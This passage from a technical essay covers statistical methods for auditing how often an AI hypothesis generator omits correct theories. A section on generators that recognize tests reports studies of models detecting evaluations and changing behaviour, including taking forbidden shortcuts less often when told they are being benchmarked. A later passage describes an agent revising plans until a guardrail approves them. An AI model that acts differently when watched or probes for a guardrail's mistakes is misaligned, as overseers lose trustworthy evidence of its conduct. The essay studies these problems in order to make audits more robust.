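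The measured $f$ is uncertain, so part of the allowed error must cover it. Suppose the judge accepts 10 of 100 true misses in the separate test, and the main audit has 300 clean items. Treating 10% as exact gives a bound of 1.10%. To get 95% confidence overall, the auditor can allow a 2.5% chance of error in the test and 2.5% in the audit. The upper limit on $f$ is then 17.6%, the limit on recorded misses is 1.22%, and the bound becomes $1.22\%/(1-0.176) = 1.48\%$.

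The opposite mistake, rejecting a true match, can't make the certificate false. It adds recorded misses, so a clean audit is less likely than with a perfect judge. But it can make a zero-miss audit pointless, because if the judge rejects 1% of true matches, even a generator that misses nothing has only a 5% chance of passing 299 items. People can reread the few recorded misses and correct the wrong rejections, but they may also persuade themselves that a real miss is a match. The test of $f$ should therefore cover the judge and the rereading together.

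An auditor can also leave the judge's errors in place and correct for them statistically. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests. In the terms of an omission audit, with $w$ the recorded miss rate and $r$ the fraction of true matches that the judge rejects, it is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{w - r}{1 - f - r}.$$

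A recorded rate of 3% with $r = 2\%$ and $f = 20\%$ gives an estimated omission rate of 1.3%. The formula is meant for estimating a rate from a reasonable number of failures. When an audit records no misses, it gives a negative number, and the auditor should use the upper bound instead.

Lee and colleagues also show how to divide the human labeling between true matches and true misses. After a pilot with about ten of each, the labeler concentrates on whichever kind will shorten the confidence interval most. When omissions are rare, their formula assigns most of the labels to true matches, because a small error in $r$ shifts the estimate a lot. The bound from a clean audit depends only on $f$, so for that bound all the labels should go to true misses.

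*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the correction into a pass-or-fail test. The test certifies an omission rate below $\theta_0$ only if the recorded miss rate is below $r + (1-f-r)\theta_0$ by a margin that covers chance variation in both the main audit and the human-labeled set. For a 1% limit and the error rates above, the threshold is 2.78% before subtracting the margin, so a good generator can pass despite the judge's false rejections.

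The method is less suited to very low omission rates. In one simulation, Feng and colleagues combined 100 human labels with 10,000 judge labels to test whether a failure rate was below 25%. At that rate, the human-labeled set contains about 25 failures, enough for a rough estimate of how many the judge catches. At a 1% rate it would contain about one, which is too few for that estimate. They note that their normal approximations may be imprecise when failures are rare, and suggest using Clopper–Pearson bounds in that case.

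Error rates measured on one generator may not apply to another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had AI judges mark exam answers from two language models and scored each judge as one minus its two error rates, so that a perfect judge scores 1 and a useless one scores 0. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. In one comparison, using the same correction for both models made the more accurate model look worse, with apparent confidence. An auditor should therefore measure $f$ again after a generator is retrained, especially if the developers used the judge's scores in training, since that could teach the generator to write the vague proposals that the judge accepts.

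In formal domains, a program can do the matching instead. Chen and colleagues compare causal graphs by their labeled arrows, and compare three-dimensional shapes block by block, which makes $f$ zero. Someone still has to decide what counts as the same hypothesis. For example, their program for logical formulas ignores the order and repetition of terms but treats some logically equivalent formulas as different.

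### Hypotheses that share a question

An auditor could take ten rival explanations of the same observation from one review article, and so easily collect 300 hypotheses from only 30 questions. But a generator that misinterprets a question may miss all ten hypotheses for that question. In the extreme case, where it always finds all ten or none, the audit contains only 30 independent trials. If the audit then finds no omissions, the upper bound on the omission rate is 9.5%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent trials would give.

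Real cases usually lie somewhere between these extremes. Let $m$ be the number of items per question and $\rho$ the correlation between the scores of two items that share a question. The design effect,

$$1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

is the factor by which this correlation increases the variance of the average score. Dividing the number of items by it gives the effective sample size. With ten items per question, even a correlation of 0.1 nearly halves the sample.

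Kaur warns against putting the effective sample size into the Clopper–Pearson formula, because the formula needs a whole number of independent trials and the design effect describes only the variance. A better model gives each question its own omission rate, drawn from a beta distribution. The table compares the bound from this beta-binomial model with the rough bound based on the effective sample size, for 300 clean items from 30 questions.

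| Correlation $\rho$ | Design effect | Effective items | 3 / effective items | Beta-binomial 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 158 | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 55 | 5.5% | 3.4% |
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 10% | 9.5% |

The rough method is too pessimistic in the middle rows but still a useful warning. The larger problem is that a clean audit provides no information about the correlation $\rho$, because every score is the same. The clustered standard error, the usual correction for grouped questions, is therefore zero.

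The correlation has to come from other data, and it varies widely. Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The clustered error was 1.10 times as large on RACE-H and 3.05 times as large on DROP, which both have several questions about each passage of text. It was 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which has the same 250 mathematics problems in ten languages. Squaring 1.88 gives a design effect of about 3.5, so the 2,500 MGSM answers were equivalent to about 700 independent ones, and $\rho$ was about 0.28. None of these figures is a good guide to whether a theory generator that misses one explanation will miss another.

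Even when an audit contains misses, 30 questions are too few for the standard correction. *GYROval* (2026) cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups and reports that, with 11 to 20 groups, tests with a nominal error rate of 5% have an actual rate of 8% to 12%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found in simulations that clustered standard errors gave unreliable intervals in small samples. Of the methods it compared, only a Bayesian model that included the grouping had the right coverage at every sample size.

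It is safer to use one item per question. The auditor draws 299 questions independently, picks one reference hypothesis at random for each, and needs no estimate of $\rho$. The cost is that the auditor has to find 299 questions. (This also gives equal weight to a question with two reference hypotheses and one with twenty, so the certificate must describe the audit distribution accordingly.)

If a question has several hypotheses, the auditor can check them all and still count the question as one trial, which fails if any hypothesis is missing. If all 299 questions in an audit pass, the auditor can be 95% confident that the generator omits at least one hypothesis on at most 1% of questions. This is stronger than a 1% limit on the omission rate per hypothesis, because the fraction missed on a question can't exceed one.

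Different questions may also be related, and whether they count as independent trials depends on how the auditor drew them. If the auditor picks accident reports at random from a large archive and writes one question for each, the draws are independent even if two reports concern similar tanks. If the auditor picks ten reports and writes thirty questions about each, the independent units are the ten reports. Kaur applies similar reasoning to adaptive tests. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last response, has run one trial. A new trial must start over with a different tester or random seed and no shared state.

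The generator shouldn't carry anything over from one item to the next either. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* lists ways in which one software failure can make the next more likely, such as a corrupted internal state. If failures come in streaks, a long run without any may only mean that testing fell between streaks. In some of the paper's scenarios, an assessor should have less confidence after testing without failures than after testing with some, because isolated failures are evidence against streaks. Resetting the generator's memory before each item removes this source of dependence, provided the deployed system also starts each item fresh.

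Running sixty items five times each gives a more precise estimate of how often the generator misses those sixty, but it doesn't produce a sample of 300 items. Reports can blur this difference. Kaur points to Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which counted four harmful cases among 328 prompts, although the testers had sampled five responses per prompt. Readers can estimate the share of prompts that led to harm but not the share of responses that were harmful, because the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses.

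### Repeated audits and repairs

A generator with a 1% omission rate passes a 299-item audit 5% of the time. If its developers commission 14 such audits with separate items, the chance that at least one finds no omissions is 51%. They could then publish only a clean audit, and readers would see nothing wrong with it.

Starting over after each miss has the same effect. An auditor who keeps drawing items until 299 in a row are clean will eventually pass any generator that doesn't always fail. With a 1% omission rate, this takes about 1,900 items on average. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, pointed out that a reactor protection system tested this way would eventually pass even if nobody ever fixed a fault.

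Auditors must report every attempt, including those they abandoned. Changing the random seed, judge or matching rule after a miss also counts as a new attempt. Someone who sees one clean audit of 299 items can't tell whether it was the only attempt or the best of 14, and those cases support very different conclusions.

If the number of attempts is known in advance, the auditor can divide the 5% error allowance among them. Fourteen attempts get 0.36% each, and certifying an omission rate of 1% then takes 561 clean items. If the number isn't known, the auditor can halve the allowance at each attempt, from 2.5% to 1.25% to 0.625%. These allowances never add up to more than 5%, so the chance of ever issuing a false 1% certificate stays below 5%. The certificate then takes 368 clean items at the first attempt, 437 at the second and 505 at the third, and each further attempt requires about 69 more.

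The same schedule works when the developers repair the generator between attempts, as long as each audit uses fresh items. If a generator misses six of 300 items and the developers train it on those six hypotheses, it may pass the same 300 items while its omission rate on other items stays close to 2%.

Littlewood and Wright show that regulators can be too lenient if they only require a repaired system to pass the original test again. That rule gives no credit for earlier successes, but it also ignores the failure as evidence that the system is unreliable. To set the length of the next test, Littlewood and Wright instead assume that the repair changed nothing and combine all the evidence. For the reactor system, the requirement was 99% confidence in a failure rate below one in 1,000. Under a flat prior, that takes 4,602 demands without failure, or 6,635 in total if one of them fails.

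A system that fails on demand 1,000 therefore has to handle another 5,635 correctly after its repair, which is a longer test than the original. If it fails on the last demand, it needs only 2,033 more. A failure adds more demands if the requirement concerns future performance. Salako gives Littlewood and Wright's figures for a 99% probability that the next 46 demands all succeed. Meeting that requirement also takes 4,602 demands if none fail, but 9,229 if one does. Even after a failure on the last demand, the system would need another 4,627, so the new test is always longer than the original.

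Littlewood and Wright leave out the possibility that a repair introduces a new fault. Fixing one line of code may make that unlikely, but retraining a theory generator can change its proposals for every question, so its earlier successes are weaker evidence about the retrained version. Their guarantee is also a posterior probability under a flat prior. It doesn't bound how often a generator just over the limit gets a certificate, as the earlier example of extending an audit from 299 to 473 items showed. The schedule of halving allowances does bound this, whatever the retraining changed, because it tests each version only on fresh items.

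Sequential methods, unlike ordinary tests, let the auditor look at the results after every item and stop at any time. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that someone who checks a p-value continuously is certain to get a false rejection eventually. The newer methods use e-values, which *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains as the winnings of a gambler in a game that is fair if the hypothesis under test is true.

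Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and bets against the hypothesis that the omission rate is 1% or higher, as if the true rate were 0.1%. Each clean item multiplies the money by $0.999/0.99$, a gain of about 0.9%. Each miss multiplies it by $0.001/0.01$, a loss of 90%. If the omission rate is exactly 1%, the expected gain is zero, and if it is higher, the gambler loses on average. In either case, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20. This is Ville's inequality, and *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) emphasizes that it does not require committing to a sample size. The auditor can issue a 95% certificate that the omission rate is below 1% as soon as the money reaches $20.

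| Misses so far | Items needed, plan fixed in advance | Items needed, betting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 332 |
| 1 | 473 | 587 |
| 2 | 628 | 842 |

With a fixed plan, the auditor has to choose one row before starting. The betting method keeps all the rows available but needs 33 extra items if there are no misses. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) points out that a betting test built from likelihood ratios is Abraham Wald's sequential test from the 1940s without its lower stopping boundary. It also proves that methods for changing clinical trials midway are formally equivalent to tests with sequential e-values.

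The zero-miss audit is the most aggressive bet of this kind. The gambler bets that the generator never misses, so each clean item multiplies the money by $1/0.99$ and a single miss loses all of it. The gambler reaches $20 after 299 clean items. No valid 95% test can certify an omission rate below 1% with fewer items, because a generator that omits 1% would produce a shorter clean run more than 5% of the time.

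The size of the bet determines which generators can pass. A generator that misses 0.5% of items meets the 1% limit, but a gambler who bets on 0.1% usually loses money on it because each miss loses too much. Betting on 0.5% instead would certify the generator after roughly 1,900 items on average. The gambler can change the bet between items, but must set each bet before seeing that item's score.

After a repair, the gambler can't carry over the winnings, because they are evidence about the old generator. Starting again with a fresh $1 and the same $20 target would be another unreported attempt. Setting the target at $40 for the first version, $80 for the second and $160 for the third has the same effect as halving the error allowance with each new version.

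Even when an audit can stop at any time, an auditor who wants to bound the omission rate has to draw every item from the audit distribution, including after a miss that suggests where to look next. Zhou and colleagues let auditors search for weak spots as they go, and sometimes reached a conclusion with only 20 observations. But they were testing whether any sizable group of inputs falls below a performance threshold, and they say that arbitrary sampling can't be used to test average performance.

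## Why the bound holds only for the audit distribution

An omission rate is an average over the audit distribution, so a generator certified at 1% can omit every hypothesis in a region that makes up 1% or less of that distribution. Suppose sabotage hypotheses make up 1% of the distribution, and the generator misses all of them but nothing else. Its omission rate is 1%, so the certificate is correct but useless to someone investigating sabotage.

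An audit can easily miss a small region of the distribution. If sabotage makes up 0.3% of the distribution, a random sample of 299 items contains no sabotage 41% of the time, and this generator then passes.

If a group of items makes up a share $\alpha$ of the distribution and the overall omission rate is $\theta$, the omission rate within the group can be as high as $\theta/\alpha$. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) defines a model's worst-case risk as its expected loss on the worst subsample of a given size. For a generator with an omission rate of 1%, that risk can be 10% on the worst tenth of items, 20% on the worst twentieth and 100% on the worst hundredth.

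After $n$ clean items, the bound for such a group is about $3/(\alpha n)$. The auditor expects $\alpha n$ items from the group, so this is roughly the bound those items would give alone. It holds for every group of that size at once, including groups nobody has thought of. But if the auditor expects fewer than three items from a group, the bound exceeds 100% and is uninformative.

### Carrying the bound to another distribution

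People rarely use a generator on exactly the mix of questions in its audit. Let $D(z)$ be the probability of item $z$ in the audit, $R(z)$ its probability in real use, and $m(z)$ the chance that the generator misses it. The two omission rates are

$$\theta_{\text{audit}} = \sum_z D(z)\,m(z), \qquad \theta_{\text{use}} = \sum_z R(z)\,m(z).$$

If no item is more than $B$ times as likely in use as in the audit, then $R(z) \le B\,D(z)$ for every item, and

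$$\theta_{\text{use}} \le \sum_z B\,D(z)\,m(z) = B\,\theta_{\text{audit}}.$$

The other way to carry the bound over uses the total variation distance $d$, which is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It equals the sum of $R(z)-D(z)$ over the items that are more likely in use. Since $m(z)$ lies between 0 and 1,

$$\theta_{\text{use}} - \theta_{\text{audit}} = \sum_z \big(R(z)-D(z)\big)\,m(z) \le \sum_{z:\,R(z)>D(z)} \big(R(z)-D(z)\big) = d.$$

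With a 1% bound from the audit, $B = 5$ gives a bound of 5% in use, and $d = 0.1$ gives 11%. Both values apply to this example:

| Kind of hypothesis | Share of audit | Share of use | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment failure | 90% | 80% | 0.89 |
| Human error | 9% | 15% | 1.67 |
| Sabotage | 1% | 5% | 5 |

The largest ratio is 5. Human error is 6 percentage points more probable in use than in the audit, and sabotage is 4 points more probable, so $d$ is 0.10. A generator that misses only sabotage has an omission rate of 1% in the audit and 5% in use, which is exactly the limit that $B$ gives. *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* (2022) bounds a model's expected loss on a shifted distribution using the Hellinger distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. That kind of bound comes to 6.7% in the example.

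The distance $d$ is more useful than $B$ when a very rare item becomes somewhat less rare. If sabotage rises from 0.01% of the audit to 1% of use, and everything else shrinks in proportion, $B$ is 100 and gives no useful limit, while $d$ is just under 0.01 and gives a limit of 2%. But collecting more audit items doesn't reduce $d$, so with $d = 0.1$ and no limit on $B$, the bound stays above 10% however many items the generator passes. With $B = 5$, by contrast, an auditor can certify 1% in use by collecting 1,497 clean items, which bound the audit rate at 0.2%.

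The ratio has to hold for every item, but the table compares only broad kinds of item. If all the sabotage items in the audit concern chemical plants but some of those in use concern software, the ratio for software sabotage is infinite. Both derivations also assume that the generator is equally likely to miss a given item in the audit and in use, which requires the same draw budget and way of asking in both.

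### Why the audit cannot supply the limit

The audit's pass-or-miss results can't determine $B$ or $d$, because those results depend on the generator and the audit distribution, whereas $B$ and $d$ depend on what people will ask later. Suppose two companies buy the generator that misses only sabotage, one to investigate worn pumps and the other to investigate suspected insider attacks. The same certificate applies to both, but the omission rate is zero for the first company and 100% for the second.

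Without a limit on $B$ or $d$, the bound in use is therefore 100%. Bad luck isn't the only way to get close to it. People often look for new theories after the obvious ones have failed, so real use may concentrate on the hypotheses that generators find hard. (A hypothesis that the audit could never draw makes $B$ infinite straight away.)

A limit has to come from knowledge of how the system will be used, such as logs of earlier questions or rules about which questions it will accept. Logs alone can't establish $B$, because an item is a question paired with a hypothesis, and logs don't list the hypotheses that the generator should have proposed. $B$ is also a maximum over all items, including those too rare to have appeared in the logs.

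### Separate certificates for separate fields

An auditor who doesn't know how use will be divided among fields can certify each field separately. Suppose there are 20 fields and the auditor wants an omission rate of at most 1% in every one. If the auditor issues a certificate only when all 20 fields pass, 299 clean items per field are enough, or 5,980 in total, with no correction for testing multiple fields.

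A certificate is false only if at least one field has an omission rate above 1%. The auditor issues the certificate only if all 299 items in that field are clean, which happens less than 5% of the time. The other 19 fields must also pass, which cannot raise that probability. Statisticians call this an intersection–union test.

The pooled bound gives almost the same answer. If the auditor draws 5,980 items at random from 20 equally common fields and finds no omissions, the average omission rate is at most 0.05%. Each field is a twentieth of the total, so $B = 20$ and the rate in any field is at most 1.0%.

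An auditor who wants to report a bound for every field, whatever the results, needs more than 299 items per field. With 299, a generator whose omission rate is just above 1% in all 20 fields would get at least one false 1% certificate about 64% of the time. The Bonferroni correction allows each field an error probability of 0.25%, so certifying 1% takes 597 clean items per field, or 11,940 in total.

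If the generator misses an item in chemistry, the extra items mean the auditor can still issue 1% certificates for the other 19 fields. In the all-or-nothing audit, the same miss rules out any certificate, and the auditor can't drop chemistry afterward and certify the rest. The auditor therefore has to choose between the two plans before seeing the results.

An audit that allows no misses also fails nearly every good generator. A generator that misses 0.1% of items in each field is at a tenth of the 1% limit, but it has only a 0.25% chance of getting through 5,980 items without a miss. It would need an omission rate of about one in 8,600 to have an even chance of passing. Allowing up to three misses in 773 items per field certifies the same 1% limit and passes the 0.1% generator about 85% of the time, but it requires 15,460 items in total.

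Twenty fields are still broad groups. Biology could pass while the generator omits every hypothesis about one family of parasites. The auditor can divide the fields further, but each group soon has few items. The table shows the bound for each group when the auditor has 6,000 items, divides them equally and finds no misses.

| Groups | Items per group | 95% bound in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 300 | 1.0% |
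| 200 | 30 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 6 | 39% |
| 6,000 | 1 | 95% |

*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) uses a more general method, which looks for the worst group of a given size without a list of groups. Its error bound also grows as the groups shrink, and the paper conjectures that this difficulty is fundamental. The difficulty arises for omissions because a generator that always misses one small group and nothing else gets the same results as a perfect generator on any audit with no items from that group.

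### Famous hypotheses and leaked items

An auditor who takes hypotheses from the literature will collect many famous ones, and a generator trained on the same literature will find those easily. Suppose 90% of audit items are famous hypotheses, which the generator never misses, and 10% are little-known ones, which it misses 5% of the time. Its omission rate on the audit distribution is 0.5%, so it has a 22% chance of getting through 299 items with no misses. If half the hypotheses that matter in use are little known, its omission rate in use is 2.5%.

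A generator may also have seen the audit items. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes this problem in a test of how well models find obscure information on the web. Answers had leaked into academic papers, blog posts and code repositories, where a model could find them during the test. In some cases the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

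If a generator has memorized half of an audit's items, 300 clean items provide only about as much evidence as 150 unmemorized ones. Unmemorized questions are then twice as common in use as in the audit, so $B = 2$ and the bound is 2%. The auditor usually doesn't know the memorized share, and a clean audit doesn't reveal it because memorized and unmemorized items have the same score.

### Generators that recognize a test

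Even a new item can look like a test. If the generator answers differently when it detects a test, its audit score may be a poor guide to how it answers the same question in use. The generator need not be acting strategically. It might give a textbook list of causes in response to an exam-style question, but only one or two guesses in response to a hurried message from a plant manager.

In the worst case, the generator never misses a hypothesis when it recognizes a test. Let $t$ be the fraction of audit items it recognizes. A clean audit then bounds the omission rate on unrecognized items at only about

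$$\frac{3}{n(1-t)},$$

which has the same form as the bound for a judge who lets misses through.

Current language models can recognize a large fraction of tests when asked. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of ordinary test records as tests, compared with 5.38% of real-use records. With $t = 98.9\%$, 300 clean items give an upper bound of 90% on the omission rate for unrecognized items. Models could recognize tests much less often when not asked, but an auditor would need evidence of that before using a smaller $t$.

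These figures also give a lower bound on $d$. If a classifier flags 98.9% of one distribution and 5.4% of another, the total variation distance between them is at least 0.935. Carrying a 1% bound from such a test to real use would raise it to at least 94.5%. If a classifier fails to tell two distributions apart, that doesn't prove they are close, since a better classifier might succeed.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 746 records of tests and real use. It measured the probability that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each closed-source family did best. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar trend, in which detection improved with model size according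 to a power law.

An auditor can't rule out that a model recognized a test by checking its output for remarks about being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared the internal activity of six open-weight models with what they wrote. In each model, a linear measurement of that activity separated test prompts from real ones better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to an honesty test gave no sign of awareness that it was a test, and the internal measurement hardly predicted which responses did give a sign.

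Recognizing an audit matters only if it changes what the generator proposes, and the evidence on behavior is more mixed. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that the internal representations of Claude Sonnet 5 largely distinguish tests from real use, but that the effects on behavior had so far been modest. In November, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reported a larger effect in one of two Claude models given a task designed to tempt them into a forbidden shortcut. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark cut the rate of shortcuts from 34% to 7% for Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. This was a quick experiment on one task, but the gap between the two versions suggests that results from an earlier generator may be a poor guide to whether a new one behaves differently in tests.

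Some developers have already found test results hard to use for this reason. Anthropic decided not to report full results from one set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often recognized them as tests (quoted in Willison, 2025). Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of testing has already influenced alignment evaluation results. In Anthropic's automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge model found that such awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company barely estimates how much behavior changed, or in which direction.

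The direction of the difference between a generator's behavior in an audit and in use isn't obvious. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models succeeded less often in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured had a large effect, with correct and incorrect descriptions pushing in opposite directions. The danger for an omission audit is that the generator works out that completeness is being measured and searches harder than it would in use. A generator that guesses wrong might propose fewer hypotheses in the audit, which would make a clean result less likely but would not make the certificate false.

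### Secret items, real questions and oversampling

The usual defense against memorization is to write new items and keep them secret until the audit. This works, but secret items can still look like tests. Two of the tests Williams and colleagues used were private, yet GPT-5.2 classified 98.9% and 99.5% of their records as tests. Its reasoning referred mostly to obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions. New items can also shift the audit distribution. If the auditor takes every hypothesis from papers published in the past month, the certificate covers recent hypotheses, and extending it to older ones again requires a limit on $B$ or $d$.

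Both problems are smaller when the audit uses questions from real use. Williams and colleagues took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of these replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations. With $t = 5.12\%$, the worst-case bound after 300 clean items is 1.05%, compared with 90% for the ordinary tests.

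An omission auditor could likewise replay questions that users had put to an earlier generator. Williams and colleagues only had to check the new replies for misbehavior, but an omission auditor has to know what is missing from them. Experts would therefore have to write reference hypotheses for every sampled question, and their lists could also have gaps.

Past use may also differ from future use. Williams and colleagues describe their forecasts as conditional on the sampled traffic, which excluded business customers and conversations with attached files. Their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for using the browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 35.2. Most of the large errors came from differences between the replay setup and the live product. With a perfect replay, the largest remaining error would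 have been a factor of about 2.5. This suggests that changes in what people ask caused much smaller errors, but the evidence comes from successive versions of one chat product and may not carry over to a theory generator with a new kind of user.

Auditors without access to private logs could start from public ones. Forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

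Sampling from real use leaves rare but serious questions underrepresented. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of one million. They suggest sampling risky cases more heavily and correcting for the resulting bias.

For an omission audit, suppose sabotage makes up 1% of use and the auditor can afford 600 items. A random sample would contain about six sabotage items. If the whole audit is clean, the overall bound is 0.5%, but six items bound the omission rate for sabotage at only 39%. If the auditor instead takes 300 sabotage items and 300 others, and all are clean, the bound is 1% for each group and therefore 1% overall. The overall bound is twice as high, and the bound for sabotage is about 40 times lower. That is a good trade if missing sabotage would be costly. (An auditor could also weight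 items by posterior probability or potential harm, but the omission rate would then measure something different.)

An overall estimate has to weight misses by how common each type of item is in use. Three misses among the 300 sabotage items and none among the others give a raw rate of 0.5%, but the estimated rate in use is only 0.01%, because sabotage makes up 1% of use. Without this correction, difficult questions are a poor basis for forecasts. Among behaviors whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replayed traffic correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

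### The same limit in LawZero's accuracy guarantee

The accuracy argument for the Scientist AI has the same restriction. In Assumption 4.13 of the 2026 safety paper, Bengio and colleagues assume that the Predictor's answers converge to the correct posterior probabilities over the distribution of deployment queries as training continues. At any stage of training, the Predictor may still be far off on some queries, but the total probability of those queries shrinks toward zero.

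From this they prove that the Predictor eventually becomes cautious, meaning it is rarely confident when the correct posterior isn't. At one setting of their definition, a failure is an answer below 5% when the posterior is above 10%, or an answer above 95% when the posterior is below 90%. The guardrail that lost theory C would fail by this definition, since it estimated harm at 1.4% when the correct figure was 19.1%. They state the restriction in Remark 4.15: "The guarantee we provide is distributional." After any finite amount of training, the Predictor may still be overconfident on queries that are rare in deployment.

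The assumption is about the deployment distribution itself, so unlike an audit result, it doesn't have to carry over from a different distribution. But nobody can sample from the deployment distribution in advance, and it depends on who or what chooses the queries. If an agent keeps changing its plan until the guardrail approves it, the queries will concentrate on the guardrail's mistakes, even if those mistakes were rare among ordinary questions. The assumption covers this case only if the Predictor also converges on the queries that such an agent produces.

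Bengio and colleagues separately require that safety-relevant queries make up at least a share $\tau_s$ of the training distribution. This is oversampling again, applied to training, with a similar effect. If the loss on each query can't be negative, the average loss on safety-relevant queries is at most $1/\tau_s$ times the overall average. With $\tau_s = 5\%$, the average loss on these queries could be up to 20 times the overall average, and the loss on one kind of harm could be higher still.

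## How missed hypotheses change predictions

An omission matters to a guardrail only if it changes the predicted probability of harm. In a system that averages over theories, like the 2025 Scientist AI design, how much that probability can change depends on the posterior weight of the missing theories.

### The bound on the prediction error

Suppose the generator omits theories with total posterior weight $w$, where $w<1$, and the estimator rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1. Let $K$ be the average prediction of the theories it kept and $M$ the average prediction of the missing ones, both weighted by posterior weight. The full answer is

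$$P = (1-w)K + wM,$$

but the system reports $K$. The error is therefore

$$P - K = w(M-K).$$

Since $K$ and $M$ are both probabilities, they differ by at most 1, so $|P-K| \le w$. In the three-theory example, omitting C removes 20% of the weight and moves the prediction by 17.7 percentage points.

The error reaches $w$ only if the missing theories all make the event certain and the remaining theories all make it impossible, or the reverse. If the missing and remaining theories give the event the same probability on average, the omission doesn't change the prediction.

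Given the missing weight $w$ and the reported answer $K$, $P$ must lie between $(1-w)K$ and $(1-w)K+w$. If $K$ is 1.4% and $w$ is 20%, the range is 1.1% to 21.1%, and a cautious guardrail with a 5% threshold would block the action. But the system can't calculate $w$ at run time without the theories it failed to propose, so an audit has to estimate how large $w$ usually is.

The bound covers only the effect of omissions. If the estimator also misjudges the theories it receives, moving the average by up to $e$, the total error can be as large as $w+e$.

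### Drawing theories by posterior weight

To measure the omitted weight, the auditor draws a question, draws one reference theory with probability equal to its posterior weight, and checks whether the generator proposed it. If the generator omits weight $w$ on that question, the chance of a miss is exactly $w$. The miss rate over all questions is therefore the average omitted weight, and 300 clean items bound it at about 1%. The average prediction error due to omissions is then at most one percentage point. (The weights here are shares of the reference class, and the questions must come from the intended distribution of use.)

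Accountants use the same idea when they check a company's books. *Dollar-unit sampling and “taint”* explains that auditors draw items with probability proportional to their reported value, so a large invoice is more likely to be drawn than a small one. An omission audit uses posterior probability in place of dollars.

An average loss of 1% can still include large losses on some questions, but Markov's inequality limits how many. At most 10% of questions can lose more than 10% of their weight, because otherwise those questions alone would push the average above 1%. By the same argument, at most 2% can lose more than half.

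An audit with one draw per question can't improve on this. A generator that loses 10% of the weight on a tenth of questions has the same miss rate, and so the same chance of passing, as one that loses all the weight on 1% of questions. To tell them apart, the auditor can draw several theories for each question and check them all against the same list of proposals. With 30 draws, a question that has lost more than 10% of its weight produces at least one miss over 95% of the time. If 300 questions produce no misses, at most about 1.04% of questions can have lost that much. This takes 9,000 comparisons, but the generator still answers only 300 questions.

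### Losses between zero and one

An auditor who has posterior weights for every reference theory can skip the random draw and calculate $w$ directly for each question. Each score is then a loss between 0 and 1 instead of a hit or a miss, and the zero-miss bound still holds.

To see why, let $L$ be the loss on a random question and $\mu$ its average. A loss can't exceed 1, so $\mu \le \Pr(L>0)$. The chance that one question has no loss is therefore at most $1-\mu$, and for $n$ independent questions

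$$\Pr(\text{all } n \text{ losses are zero}) \le (1-\mu)^n.$$

This is the inequality behind the original bound, so 300 questions without any loss again bound the average loss at 0.99%.

In practice, a calculated loss will seldom be exactly zero. A generator that leaves out one eccentric theory with weight 0.01% on every question would never pass. The auditor can instead fix a small tolerance $c$ in advance and require every loss to be at most $c$. Losses above $c$ can be as large as 1, so

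$$\mu \le c + (1-c)\Pr(L>c).$$

With a tolerance of 0.1% and 300 questions within it, the bound is 1.09%, hardly worse than before.

If some losses exceed the tolerance, the auditor can use a random number to convert each loss $L$ into a full miss with probability $L$. The recorded misses then occur at rate $\mu$, so the Clopper–Pearson bound applies. This method is valid but discards the exact sizes of the losses. *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (2021) gives a method that uses these sizes and reduces to Clopper–Pearson when every loss is 0 or 1. *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable* (2019) proposes another, but proves its coverage only for some distributions and relies on simulations for others.

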